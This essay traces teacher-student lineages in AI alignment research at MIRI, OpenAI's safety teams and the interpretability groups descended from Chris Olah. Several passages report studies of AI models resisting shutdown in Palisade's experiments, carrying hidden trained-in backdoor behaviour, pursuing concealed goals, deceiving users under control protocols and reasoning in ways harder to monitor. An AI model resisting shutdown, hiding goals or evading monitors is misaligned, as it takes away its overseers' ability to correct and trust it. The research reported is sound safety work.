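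Former staff also describe pressure to agree with the leaders. When Taylor doubted that human-level AI was close, someone in the community told her that she must think herself a better judge of reasoning than Yudkowsky. She later said that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this way of settling a question. Kwa says that Soares became visibly upset when he thought people had misunderstood something, so the team learned to disagree with him less. The two complaints are about different people and several years apart, which makes a pattern more credible, but neither shows that Yudkowsky or Soares asked for deference.

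Taylor's post also connects a severe mental health crisis she had in 2017 with conditions around MIRI and CFAR. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, put more of the blame on a different social circle, and Taylor answered him in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). Soares thought Taylor was reporting her experiences truthfully as she remembered them, but had misunderstood some of their conversations. Taylor also enjoyed the research for a time, did some of her best work at MIRI, and did not regret choosing it over Google.

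### What the leavers kept

Critch did his doctorate at Berkeley before working at MIRI, and returned to Berkeley to join CHAI. He kept working with Löb's theorem and used a version of it to show how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate. He dropped MIRI's focus on a single powerful AI. In 2020 he and David Krueger argued that researchers should pay more attention to what happens when many AI systems and many groups of people interact.

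Shlegeris moved further from the mathematics. He co-founded Redwood Research, a nonprofit that experiments on language models and is best known for work on "AI control". Its researchers assume that a model may be trying to deceive its users, then look for safeguards that would work anyway, such as having a weaker but more trustworthy model check its output. Researchers at MIRI share that suspicion, but not the hope that ordinary safeguards might be enough. Kwa also moved away from the mathematics, working on interpretability at MATS after he left Soares's team. According to METR's *Thomas Kwa*, he now works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

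Before Evan Hubinger joined MIRI in 2019, they agreed that his research could be an exception to its secrecy, and he announced that he would publish anything he thought posed no meaningful risk and work with people at other institutions. He was already known for *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper he wrote with Garrabrant and three others. It asks what would happen if training produced a model that pursued its own goal. A model might learn to do well in training while pursuing a different goal, much as evolution selected people for having children and produced people who use contraception. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had discussed this danger earlier, so the paper is partly a case of students putting ideas from their teacher's circle into a form the wider field could use.

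Hubinger had also been an intern under Christiano at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). He left OpenAI in the year the paper appeared, so Christiano's supervision may have come too late to shape it. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic* (2023), Hubinger said that he would continue doing theoretical work and that his beliefs about AI safety had not undergone any major change. He also kept a formal link with MIRI, and his main criticism of the institute was that its hiring bar was too high. Hubinger now heads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. In 2024 he and his colleagues used experiments to study the worry from his theoretical paper. They trained language models to behave well until a particular cue appeared, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour.

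Taylor dropped more of MIRI's approach than the others did. At MIRI she had felt discouraged from publishing even a blog post on forecasting AI, but she later worked on the subject. She also became more interested in sociology than in the self-improvement techniques popular around CFAR.

Critch, Shlegeris and Hubinger all became better known after moving away from MIRI's original programme, as Collins would predict. The growth of experimental work could explain much of this, as it could for Leike. Someone who stayed with agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoners that MIRI pioneered, would probably have become less prominent however original they were.

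### After the turn to public argument

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and turned to public argument and policy in 2023 (MIRI 2024). According to its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to a long halt in developing the most advanced AI.

Later in 2024 MIRI closed its agent foundations team. According to *MIRI updates*, its leaders considered giving the team a different focus or sponsoring it as an independent group, but decided to part ways. A MIRI employee explained in the comments that the leaders did not have enough hope in this research to keep supporting it, though he thought it was better for the research to exist than not. Former members then had trouble finding a new home. A network called AFFINE applied for funding for several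 of them but received relatively little, which left individuals looking for their own.

Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, in September 2025. The same year, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds. It reported raising just over $1.8 million. MIRI was still promoting the book in September 2026, when Sabien announced a giveaway of 1,000 electronic copies to mark the first anniversary.

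MIRI still trains people, but now in AI governance. In *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (2025), Barnett and his colleagues invited applications for an eight-week programme in 2026. Fellows would spend a week choosing a project and seven weeks working on it under the team's guidance, and the team hoped to hire some of them. Soares had tried to teach Barnett to think about the inner workings of an ideal agent, but Barnett would be helping newcomers study how governments could control AI.

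The mathematical line depends on people such as Demski. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he says he will keep working on tiling agents, the problem Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote about eleven years earlier. He describes it more broadly, as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. He has also begun holding some of his research calls as open discussions, so a newcomer can watch him work without getting a job at MIRI.

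## OpenAI's safety teams and where their members went

Alignment researchers at OpenAI have usually learned from a team lead and from one another, and their teams have often changed leaders. Such a team can still pass on a skill if enough people stay through each change to teach the newcomers. But several of the best-known members were about equally experienced when they met, so their ties were horizontal, in Collins's terms.

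### The teams and their leads

Dario Amodei moved from Google Brain to OpenAI in 2016, and OpenAI introduced him as a main co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Christiano, who also co-wrote the paper, joined in 2017 and led alignment research there before leaving in 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

In an April 2019 talk, *Safety at OpenAI*, Geoffrey Irving listed four safety teams: Reflection, Clarity, Foresight and Robustness. Irving led Reflection, and Clarity was Olah's interpretability team. Irving has a doctorate in computer science from Stanford and had worked on theorem proving at Google Brain, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. He left for DeepMind after the talk, and by 2020 Christiano was leading Reflection.

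By 2021 the group had become the Alignment team. Christiano and Jan Leike, who had come from DeepMind, both managed it during a project on summarising books, probably one after the other, since Leike arrived the month Christiano left. Leike then led the team with Ryan Lowe.

In July 2023 Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, started the Superalignment team. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised them a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

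### Six papers on human feedback

Most of these teams shared a line of research that starts from the fact that people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define or demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of a program playing a video game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which was better.

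The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these answers. It gives each clip a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that people will prefer one clip to the other. If one clip scores a point higher, that chance is about 73%. The program then practised to earn high scores while people kept judging new clips. The researchers used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

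Christiano and his colleagues drew much of this from published work. They wrote that they followed the same basic approach as Riad Akrour's group, which had tried it on much simpler tasks. They also described their method as a possible special case of Hadfield-Menell's game between a person and a robot.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues moved from games to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Labellers picked the best of four passages, and a penalty kept the trained model from drifting too far from the original, GPT-2. This worked well for teaching a style of writing, but the summarising models mostly copied whole sentences from the text, perhaps because some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers agreed with the labellers about the best summary only 46% of the time, and with each other about 60% of the time.

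A year later Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fixed much of this by teaching the labellers. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave the labellers regular feedback. Labellers now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Some of that gain came from offering two summaries instead of four, since guessing between two produces agreement half the time. But the models also improved. People preferred the trained model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated the users' summaries.

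In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues chose a task too long for people to judge easily. Their model summarised short sections of a book and then summarised the summaries, so a labeller could check each step without reading the whole book. About 5% of the final summaries were as good as a person's. The idea of splitting a hard task into parts that people can check came partly from papers that Christiano and Leike wrote separately in 2018, when they still worked for different companies.

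*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the method to the wide range of tasks that OpenAI's customers requested. Forty contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 even when InstructGPT was more than 100 times smaller. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

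All of this depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what might happen when people can't, using a small model in their place. This model, about as capable as GPT-2, labelled examples, getting many wrong, and the researchers trained GPT-4 on those labels. Suppose the small model scores 60% on a test and GPT-4 would score 80% if trained on correct answers. If GPT-4 scores 70% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap.

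Burns and his colleagues found that on language tasks, GPT-4 trained on a weaker model's labels recovered roughly half of the performance gap between the two models. When they also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, it recovered nearly 80%. The results were much worse when GPT-4 had to predict which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, and the team concluded that human feedback alone would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. Leike, a founder of the human feedback method, was a co-author and so helped to show where it may fail, as Russell did with the off switch.

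| Year | Material to judge | Team and leads | Authors | Authors who also wrote the previous paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Clips of games and robots | Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind | 6 | – |
| 2019 | Short passages and summaries | Researchers at OpenAI | 8 | 3 |
| 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | Reflection: Christiano | 9 | 6 |
| 2021 | Summaries of books | Alignment: Christiano, Leike | 7 | 6 |
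| 2022 | Answers to customers | Alignment: Leike, Lowe | 20 | 5 |
| 2023 | Test questions, chess puzzles and ChatGPT answers | Superalignment: Leike, Sutskever | 12 | 2 |

Most people who worked on the 2020 and 2021 papers had also worked on the previous one, so newcomers could learn from people who had made the earlier mistakes. Only Leike and Jeff Wu worked on both the InstructGPT paper and the 2023 paper. Wu is the only person who worked on all five papers from 2019 onwards, and Christiano is an author of every paper except the last.

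Stiennon and colleagues published how they trained their labellers, so others may not have needed to work with them to learn this practical skill. A group outside OpenAI, led by Florian Böhm, also trained a summarising model on human ratings in the same year as Ziegler. Contact with OpenAI's teams may still have given people a head start. Anthropic and DeepMind, two of the first companies to train their own chatbots on human ratings, both employed former members of those teams. Many groups without such ties have since adopted the method.

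### Allies and students

Christiano and Leike began as allies. In 2017 they worked for different companies, both were around the end of their doctorates, and neither supervised the other. Irving and then Christiano led the same team, and Leike and Sutskever led another together. Amodei was senior to Christiano at the company, but Christiano had been writing about alignment for years before joining. Collins would class all five as a horizontal circle of peers.

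The younger authors are more likely to have been Christiano's students. Stiennon and colleagues name him as their team lead, which is some evidence that he supervised them. Being team lead can't mean he taught every author, because one was Amodei, who was a vice president of the company by the end of that year. Wu co-wrote the GPT-2 paper before his first paper on human feedback, so his tie to Christiano probably came too late to explain his first major work but early enough to have helped with the later ones.

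Beth Barnes is the clearest case of a student. She worked with Christiano at OpenAI on debate, which he, Irving and Amodei had proposed in 2018. Debate is a zero-sum game in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

Barnes and Christiano found a serious problem with debate. A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that an honest opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the mistake. Barnes later joined the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded, and started a group there to test what AI models could do. The group became independent in 2023 as METR, with Barnes as its head.

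She did her major work after the tie, on a different subject from her teacher's, as Collins would predict. Christiano's former intern Hubinger also leads a research team. Having two such students is a good record for one teacher, but OpenAI presumably chose both from many applicants, so selection could explain part of it.

Collin Burns was Steinhardt's student before he worked for Leike. In the acknowledgements of the 2023 paper, he thanks Hendrycks, Steinhardt and Christiano for "many formative discussions over the years". Christiano had left OpenAI before Burns arrived, so some of his influence on the Superalignment team came through conversations with Burns, who had never worked for him. A chart of team leads would not show this influence, and a count of teacher ties probably wouldn't either.

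### What they took with them

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei was leaving. He and a few colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. The project became Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. The founders included Olah; Tom Brown, who had worked on the first two human-feedback papers; and Jack Clark, who had joined OpenAI at about the same time as Amodei.

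Amodei has since said the group believed that models would keep improving as companies used more computing power to train them, and that this would not by itself make the models safe. Both claims were already public, but working together on GPT-2 and GPT-3 may have given the group the confidence to act on them. The group also brought the method of training with human feedback to Anthropic, which used it on its early assistants. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers replaced some of the human judgments with those of an AI model following written principles.

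Christiano left a month after Amodei's announcement to do more theoretical work, and founded ARC. In its first report, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how to get a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. Burns and colleagues presented their experiments as a way to study problems like this one, so Christiano was still influencing research at OpenAI almost three years after he left.

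Irving kept working on debate at DeepMind, where he led the Scalable Alignment Team. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), he discusses three projects meant as steps toward AI debate. One used language models to find flaws in language models, another trained a model to support its claims with citations, and the third examined how uncertain a model should be about the quality of an answer.

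Geoffrey Irving later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In 2024 he wrote a paper on debate with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, listed in ML Anthology's *Irving, Geoffrey*. They designed rules under which an honest debater can win with modest computation, even against a dishonest one that uses far more. By June 2026 he had co-founded Resolution, an organisation that works on aligning superintelligence, according to 80,000 Hours. Irving has kept working on the same subject through several changes of employer, whereas Barnes moved to a different subject soon after leaving OpenAI.

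When Leike resigned in 2024, he said that safety had come second to "shiny products" and that the team he led with Sutskever had struggled to get enough computing power. He joined Anthropic later that month to continue similar work. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI, but then co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release no products until it had built a safe superintelligence.

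### OpenAI's safety work in 2026

A separate OpenAI group, called safety systems, worked on the safety of the company's products. Lilian Weng led it until 2024, when Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, took over. Heidecke's departure became public in July 2026 (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, and by August OpenAI was calling her "our head of safety". The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety.

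According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI denied it. Neither side disputes that separate senior researchers now handle biological and cyber risks, so a newcomer would probably learn from a specialist in one kind of risk.

Glaese may connect the current leadership to the older teams. She worked at DeepMind while Irving led its Scalable Alignment Team, and according to ML Anthology, both helped write a 2022 paper on measuring harmful text. If he supervised her, OpenAI's safety leadership partly descends from Reflection through DeepMind, a competitor. Their joint work does not show that he supervised her, and she could have learned as much from other colleagues there.

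Christiano has also returned, but only in an oversight role. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 and sits on its safety and security committee. The board governs the company's safety practices, so he now has some authority over the successors of the team he once led.

Other people have moved between these organisations without following any one teacher. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Wang had been an intern at OpenAI in 2019 and led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before returning in 2025. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, where he studied misalignment in AI models. The three had started a paper together on monitoring AI models by reading the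 models' written reasoning before they became colleagues at OpenAI, and they seem to have formed their alliance as equals from several organisations.

At OpenAI, they most valued being able to disagree openly and draw on outside experts. They deny leaking to the press and believe they stayed within the bounds of their jobs when they dealt with outside groups. They also worry that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

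David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 launches before he resigned, was more critical of the culture. He wrote in an essay that month that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, since a company can let its researchers speak freely and still release products too quickly.

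Former colleagues also disagree about how fast to develop AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, Irving thinks the leading companies' alignment plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He thinks governments should slow development now. In OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and accepted that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

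Korbak and his colleagues had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR. But in November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four outside groups that would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. METR's founder used to work at OpenAI, and Balesni had worked at both Apollo and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which assessors with so many former colleagues at OpenAI are likely to need.

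## Interpretability research from Chris Olah onwards

Chris Olah, who founded OpenAI's Clarity team, has no degree. Several people who worked with him there and later at Anthropic have become prominent, and together they form the clearest lineage in alignment research outside the universities. A self-taught founder would be evidence against Collins's theory, so Olah's training matters here as much as his students' careers.

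### Olah's teachers

Olah took time off from university in Toronto to attend the trial of an acquaintance whom the police had mistaken for a bomb-maker. The court acquitted the man, but Olah never returned to university. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gives people under 20 money to work on their own projects, and he spent about a year working on 3D printers.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who had co-written the standard textbook on quantum computing, was then writing a textbook on neural networks and trying out the material in a seminar in Toronto, which Olah attended. Olah recalls in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* that for six months or a year Nielsen "basically treated me like one of his grad students". Nielsen also told him that the physicist Richard Feynman could solve integrals his colleagues couldn't because he had learned different tools.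 Olah made his name in a similar way. Hardly anyone else could both understand the ideas in machine learning and draw them well, though he was not an exceptional artist or machine learning expert.

Olah's friend Dario Amodei, then a graduate student, introduced him to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Over dinner, Karnofsky told Olah that the 3D printing project did not seem valuable, though it might teach him useful skills. Olah was annoyed, and it took him a few years to feel grateful. The remark played a small part in his move to machine learning.

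Olah then began writing to laboratories. He spent about a week on an email to Yoshua Bengio, who accepted him as a doctoral student, but Olah didn't take up the place. After he gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean, one of the company's most senior engineers, offered him an internship, which lasted two years. Google Brain had about 30 people at the time, and several of them had children Olah's age. He says his colleagues were generous with their time and that he learned a lot from them.

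None of them could have taught Olah interpretability, because very few people were working on it. One of those few, Alexander Mordvintsev, made the discovery behind DeepDream. He reversed the usual training setup by keeping the network fixed and changing the image, step by step, so that the neurons in a chosen layer fired more and more strongly. The results were hallucinatory pictures full of dogs and slugs. Olah dropped his other projects to work on this, and he and his colleagues found that the method could show what a network had learned to detect. When they generated an image of a barbell, for example, it included an arm holding the barbell.

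Olah had at least two teachers before his major work, both eminent in neighbouring subjects, as Collins would expect of someone who starts a field. Nielsen's help is the better evidence that teaching mattered, because he gave months of personal attention to Olah when Olah was a teenager or nearly one and had no results. Dean's help was partly access to colleagues and computers, and by then Olah had modest results and a prestigious fellowship, so he was already being selected for his promise. Olah also credits private study, and the account rests on his own memory. Still, his career is a poor argument for doing without a teacher, and he advises almost everyone who asks him about skipping university to go.

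### The groups Olah built

At Google, Olah helped to found *Distill*, an online journal for clear explanations of machine learning. He thought bad notation and half-digested ideas had left the field with a "research debt" that made it harder for every newcomer to learn. Good explanations should make a personal teacher less necessary, which would also reduce the advantage of being Olah's student.

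Olah left Google because he wanted to build a group around his approach to interpretability, and his manager and Dean agreed that another company might suit it better. At OpenAI, the Clarity team studied "circuits", small sets of connected neurons that do an identifiable job. For instance, a neuron that detects cars might combine the outputs of neurons that detect windows and wheels. The team's best-known statement of this approach is *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter.

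Carter was still working with Olah at Anthropic four years later, when they advertised jobs on the interpretability team with Adam Jermyn, Josh Batson and Tom Henighan (*Circuits Updates*, 2024). The team now also takes in newcomers through the Anthropic Fellows Program. As a fellow, Kola Ayonrinde led a project that improved a technique for reading which concepts a model is representing partway through its processing (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, *Circuits Updates*, 2026).

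Not all of these people were Olah's students. Carter looks more like a long-standing collaborator, and Ayonrinde's documented tie is to Jack Lindsey. Nanda and Cammarata are the best cases for studying what happens to people who learned from Olah, because both worked closely with him early on and have since rejected part of what his groups believed.

### What Nanda took from Anthropic

In 2021 Olah's team at Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which compares interpretability to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read (quoted in testingthewaters, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026). Nanda used the same comparison a little over a year later, talking to Filan on AXRP. He added that he was holding himself to an extremely high standard, because he wanted to know which algorithms a network was running,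 from input to output.

At Anthropic he worked on one of the most encouraging examples, the "induction head". It finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned Neel Nanda, the model is more likely to predict "Nanda" after the next "Neel". The team found this circuit in tiny two-layer models, then in every language model they checked, up to 13 billion parameters. This suggested that findings from toy models might carry over to large ones.

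Nanda's best-known paper came after he left. It is about a small network that learns to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. The network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts getting new ones right. Nanda and his co-authors, who included Steinhardt and Chan, found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles with the formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Once they knew this, they could watch the method forming during training, well before the network's scores on new examples improved.

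This work was independent of Olah but followed his programme closely. So Nanda became known by extending his teacher's approach while it was new and few others were using it. Collins would have expected him to need an intellectual position of his own sooner.

### MATS and Nanda's students

Nanda now does most of his mentoring through MATS, where he has mentored about 60 people, nearly one in ten of all participants. MATS began in late 2021 at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group, and has since expanded well beyond technical alignment. Its winter 2027 programme includes research streams in governance, forecasting, computer security and biosecurity, with mentors in cities including London, Washington and Montreal.

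His stream has its own stages. For the round that began in autumn 2025, they were:

| Stage | People | Time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Open to all | 12 to 20 hours | Research on a problem of the applicant's choice, with a written report |
| Exploration | About 32 | 5 weeks online, paid | Three weeks of part-time preparation, then a two-week research sprint in pairs |
| Research | About 8 | 12 weeks in Berkeley, paid | Each pair wrote a paper and met Nanda for 90 minutes a week |

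Some people stay on to finish the paper or write a second one. In recent rounds, everyone who reached the research stage published as a joint first author at a leading machine learning conference.

These papers took surprisingly little teaching. Each pair got 90 minutes a week for 12 weeks, or 18 hours in total, plus some written messages. Soares talked to his team at MIRI for roughly 40 hours over the same length of time, and they produced much less. Nanda may be a better teacher or have better students. But the subject probably matters too, because students can run an experiment on a small model and learn within a day that an idea was wrong, whereas Soares's students depended on him to tell them.

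Selection is certainly strong. By the time the weekly meetings start, Nanda has read up to 20 hours' worth of each person's research, seen the results of a two-week sprint, and turned away three quarters of the exploration group. He chooses for promise rather than experience. In the round before this one, five of the eight had done almost no interpretability research. But Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels had each written several good papers before they came to him, so he can't have been the source of that ability, though both say he still helped them.

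Many of the people who narrowly missed the research stage also got help, which weakens them as a comparison group. In one round, Nanda worked with eight to ten of them on papers based on their sprints, and five found other mentors at MATS, though these two groups may overlap.

At least three of Nanda's former students now lead teams. Conmy leads applied interpretability at Google DeepMind, under Nanda, and two others, including Bloom, lead teams at the AI Security Institute. If we count Nielsen, the chain from him through Olah, Nanda and Bloom to Bloom's own students has reached five generations in about 13 years. Among the philosophers Collins studied, that would take more than a century. Students in this field start teaching long before anyone can know whether their work will last, so a long chain is little evidence of the quality of what its teachers pass on.

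Nanda thinks a mentor doesn't have to be eminent. He told 80,000 Hours that newcomers should write to junior researchers instead of team leads, because someone who joined his team in the last six months has more time and can often teach a beginner quite well. If he is right, the reason so many successful people had eminent teachers may mainly be that everyone asks those teachers first.

### Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

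Both disagreements with Olah's groups concern what a network's neurons do. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the results, and outputs a number called its activation. If each neuron stood for one concept, a researcher could label them all and tell from their activations what the network was doing. In 2019 Olah and Cammarata studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google, and found reasons to doubt that each neuron stands for one concept. The most famous example was a neuron that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. They also found a car-detecting neuron that seemed to feed into a set of dog-detecting neurons. Researchers call a neuron with several unrelated jobs "polysemantic".

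The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. Suppose it has two neurons and needs to represent cars, dogs and violins. It can give each concept a direction, with 120 degrees between them:

- cars: (1, 0)
- dogs: (−0.5, 0.87)
- violins: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later neuron checks for a concept by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that concept's pair and adding the results. If the picture contains only a car, the sum is 1 for cars and −0.5 for dogs and violins, and the network can ignore negative sums. If it contains a car and a dog, each scores 0.5 instead of 1, so the trick works well only when the concepts rarely appear together.

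The first neuron would respond to all three concepts. Rotating all three directions by the same angle would work just as well, so which concepts share a neuron would be close to arbitrary, and we would learn almost nothing from looking at one neuron alone.

Researchers who accepted this explanation needed a way to recover the directions, and Olah's team at Anthropic did much to popularise the *sparse autoencoder* for this purpose. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations by adding up a few directions from a long list. In the example, it would ideally find three directions for the two neurons. The researcher then studies the directions instead of the neurons.

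### Nanda gives up on full reverse-engineering

Nanda's team at DeepMind also invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. The ones it built for a single family of models, Gemma 2, took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as GPT-3. By July 2025, Nanda thought the method was useful but overrated. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him that month, Nanda used to think interpretability had a small chance of achieving something enormous, but had come to think it had a large chance of achieving something moderately important.

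Nanda had three main reasons. The first was that he did not expect interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceiving anyone. Understanding 90% of a model isn't enough, because the deception could be in the other 10%, and he thinks models are too complicated and messy for researchers to close this gap in time. He thinks no other method will give a guarantee either, so he wants to combine several imperfect ones.

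His second reason is that sparse autoencoders often did worse than a much simpler method, the *linear probe*. A probe takes labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and finds the direction in the network's activations that best separates them. Probes detected harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy, even when the wording had tricked the model into answering, and they need little enough computation to run on every conversation. Sparse autoencoders were also prone to odd entries, such as one for words that begin with E but are not "elephant". They did better when nobody knew what to look for, as in a competition at Anthropic to discover a model's secret objective, which the teams with sparse autoencoders won.

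The third reason is that researchers sometimes need no special tools. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, had shown models resisting shutdown while they worked through a set of mathematics problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, on Nanda's team, read one model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was just trying to finish the job. When he told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more, it stopped resisting.

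In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems directly. Nanda wrote the announcement with seven colleagues, including Conmy and Engels. At least the former students he had hired followed him to the new position.

A year later Olah's old team made a similar move. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, but over the past year had turned towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey gives reasons other than the student's influence, above all that Anthropic's models had misbehaved and somebody had to find out why. DeepMind and Anthropic were facing similar models and pressures, so they may have reached the same view separately.

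They had also stayed in touch. In 2025 Nanda and people from Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked with Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues to repeat and extend recent experiments on tracing circuits in language models. This departure was much friendlier than the ones Collins describes.

Nanda was already leading the DeepMind team when he began to lose faith in Olah's approach in mid-2024, so he did not become eminent by departing from it. Leading a team may even have made it easier for him to change his mind, since he no longer needed anyone's approval to work on something else.

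One of his arguments has since weakened. He told Wiblin that being able to read a model's reasoning in English was remarkably convenient but fragile. Lindsey now reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If this continues, researchers will depend more on tools for examining a model's internals, although these could be simple probes.

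### Cammarata goes back to the neurons

Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, gave up a different part of what he and Olah had believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay published in October 2026, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for what they had seen in InceptionV1. He says that he and much of the field believed the mistaken explanation.

Cammarata first argues that if the network had stored the car among the dog neurons to save space, later neurons should have been reading that combination to get the car back, and he found that none did. He adds that this was the only circuit of its kind he and Olah ever showed, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second. The neuron for cats and cars also has an ordinary explanation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, it was responding to a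 V shape that cats and cars share.

His second argument comes from retraining InceptionV1. He and Olah had understood almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He added design improvements that other researchers had since invented to help deep networks learn, and kept its size and training data the same. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller networks stood for broader concepts. A small network had one neuron for cars, where a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If networks used superposition when they had too few neurons, the small networks' neurons should have been the hardest to interpret.

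Cammarata thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from what he calls "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends what it detects to related patterns as it trains. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's training history shows that each pattern grew out of the one before, but someone who saw only the end result would think it detected two unrelated things.

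For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a "pole". About 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. Three years earlier, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Better tools explain some of the difference, and so does the counting method, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative would count as two poles with one job each. He warns that the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

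Cammarata dropped superposition but kept most of the approach he had worked on with Olah, which was to look at neurons and trace the circuits between them. Collins says Wittgenstein and Carnap used their training in much the same way. Nanda, who also learned from Olah, stopped trying to explain whole networks but was willing to keep any tool that proved useful. Cammarata has become the leading optimist about explaining whole networks.

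Cammarata broke with the earlier view after about seven years, and says he was pessimistic for much of that time. He can now watch neurons develop during training and use AI agents to run many experiments, neither of which was easy in 2019. These new tools explain the timing of his break at least as well as any wish to stand apart from Olah.

### Other researchers test the claim

Some of the evidence for using neurons in explanations came earlier, from outside this lineage. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues, including Jacob Steinhardt, found that explanations built from neurons need about as few parts as those built from sparse autoencoders. If neurons were as tangled as many people had thought, the autoencoder explanations should have needed far fewer parts.

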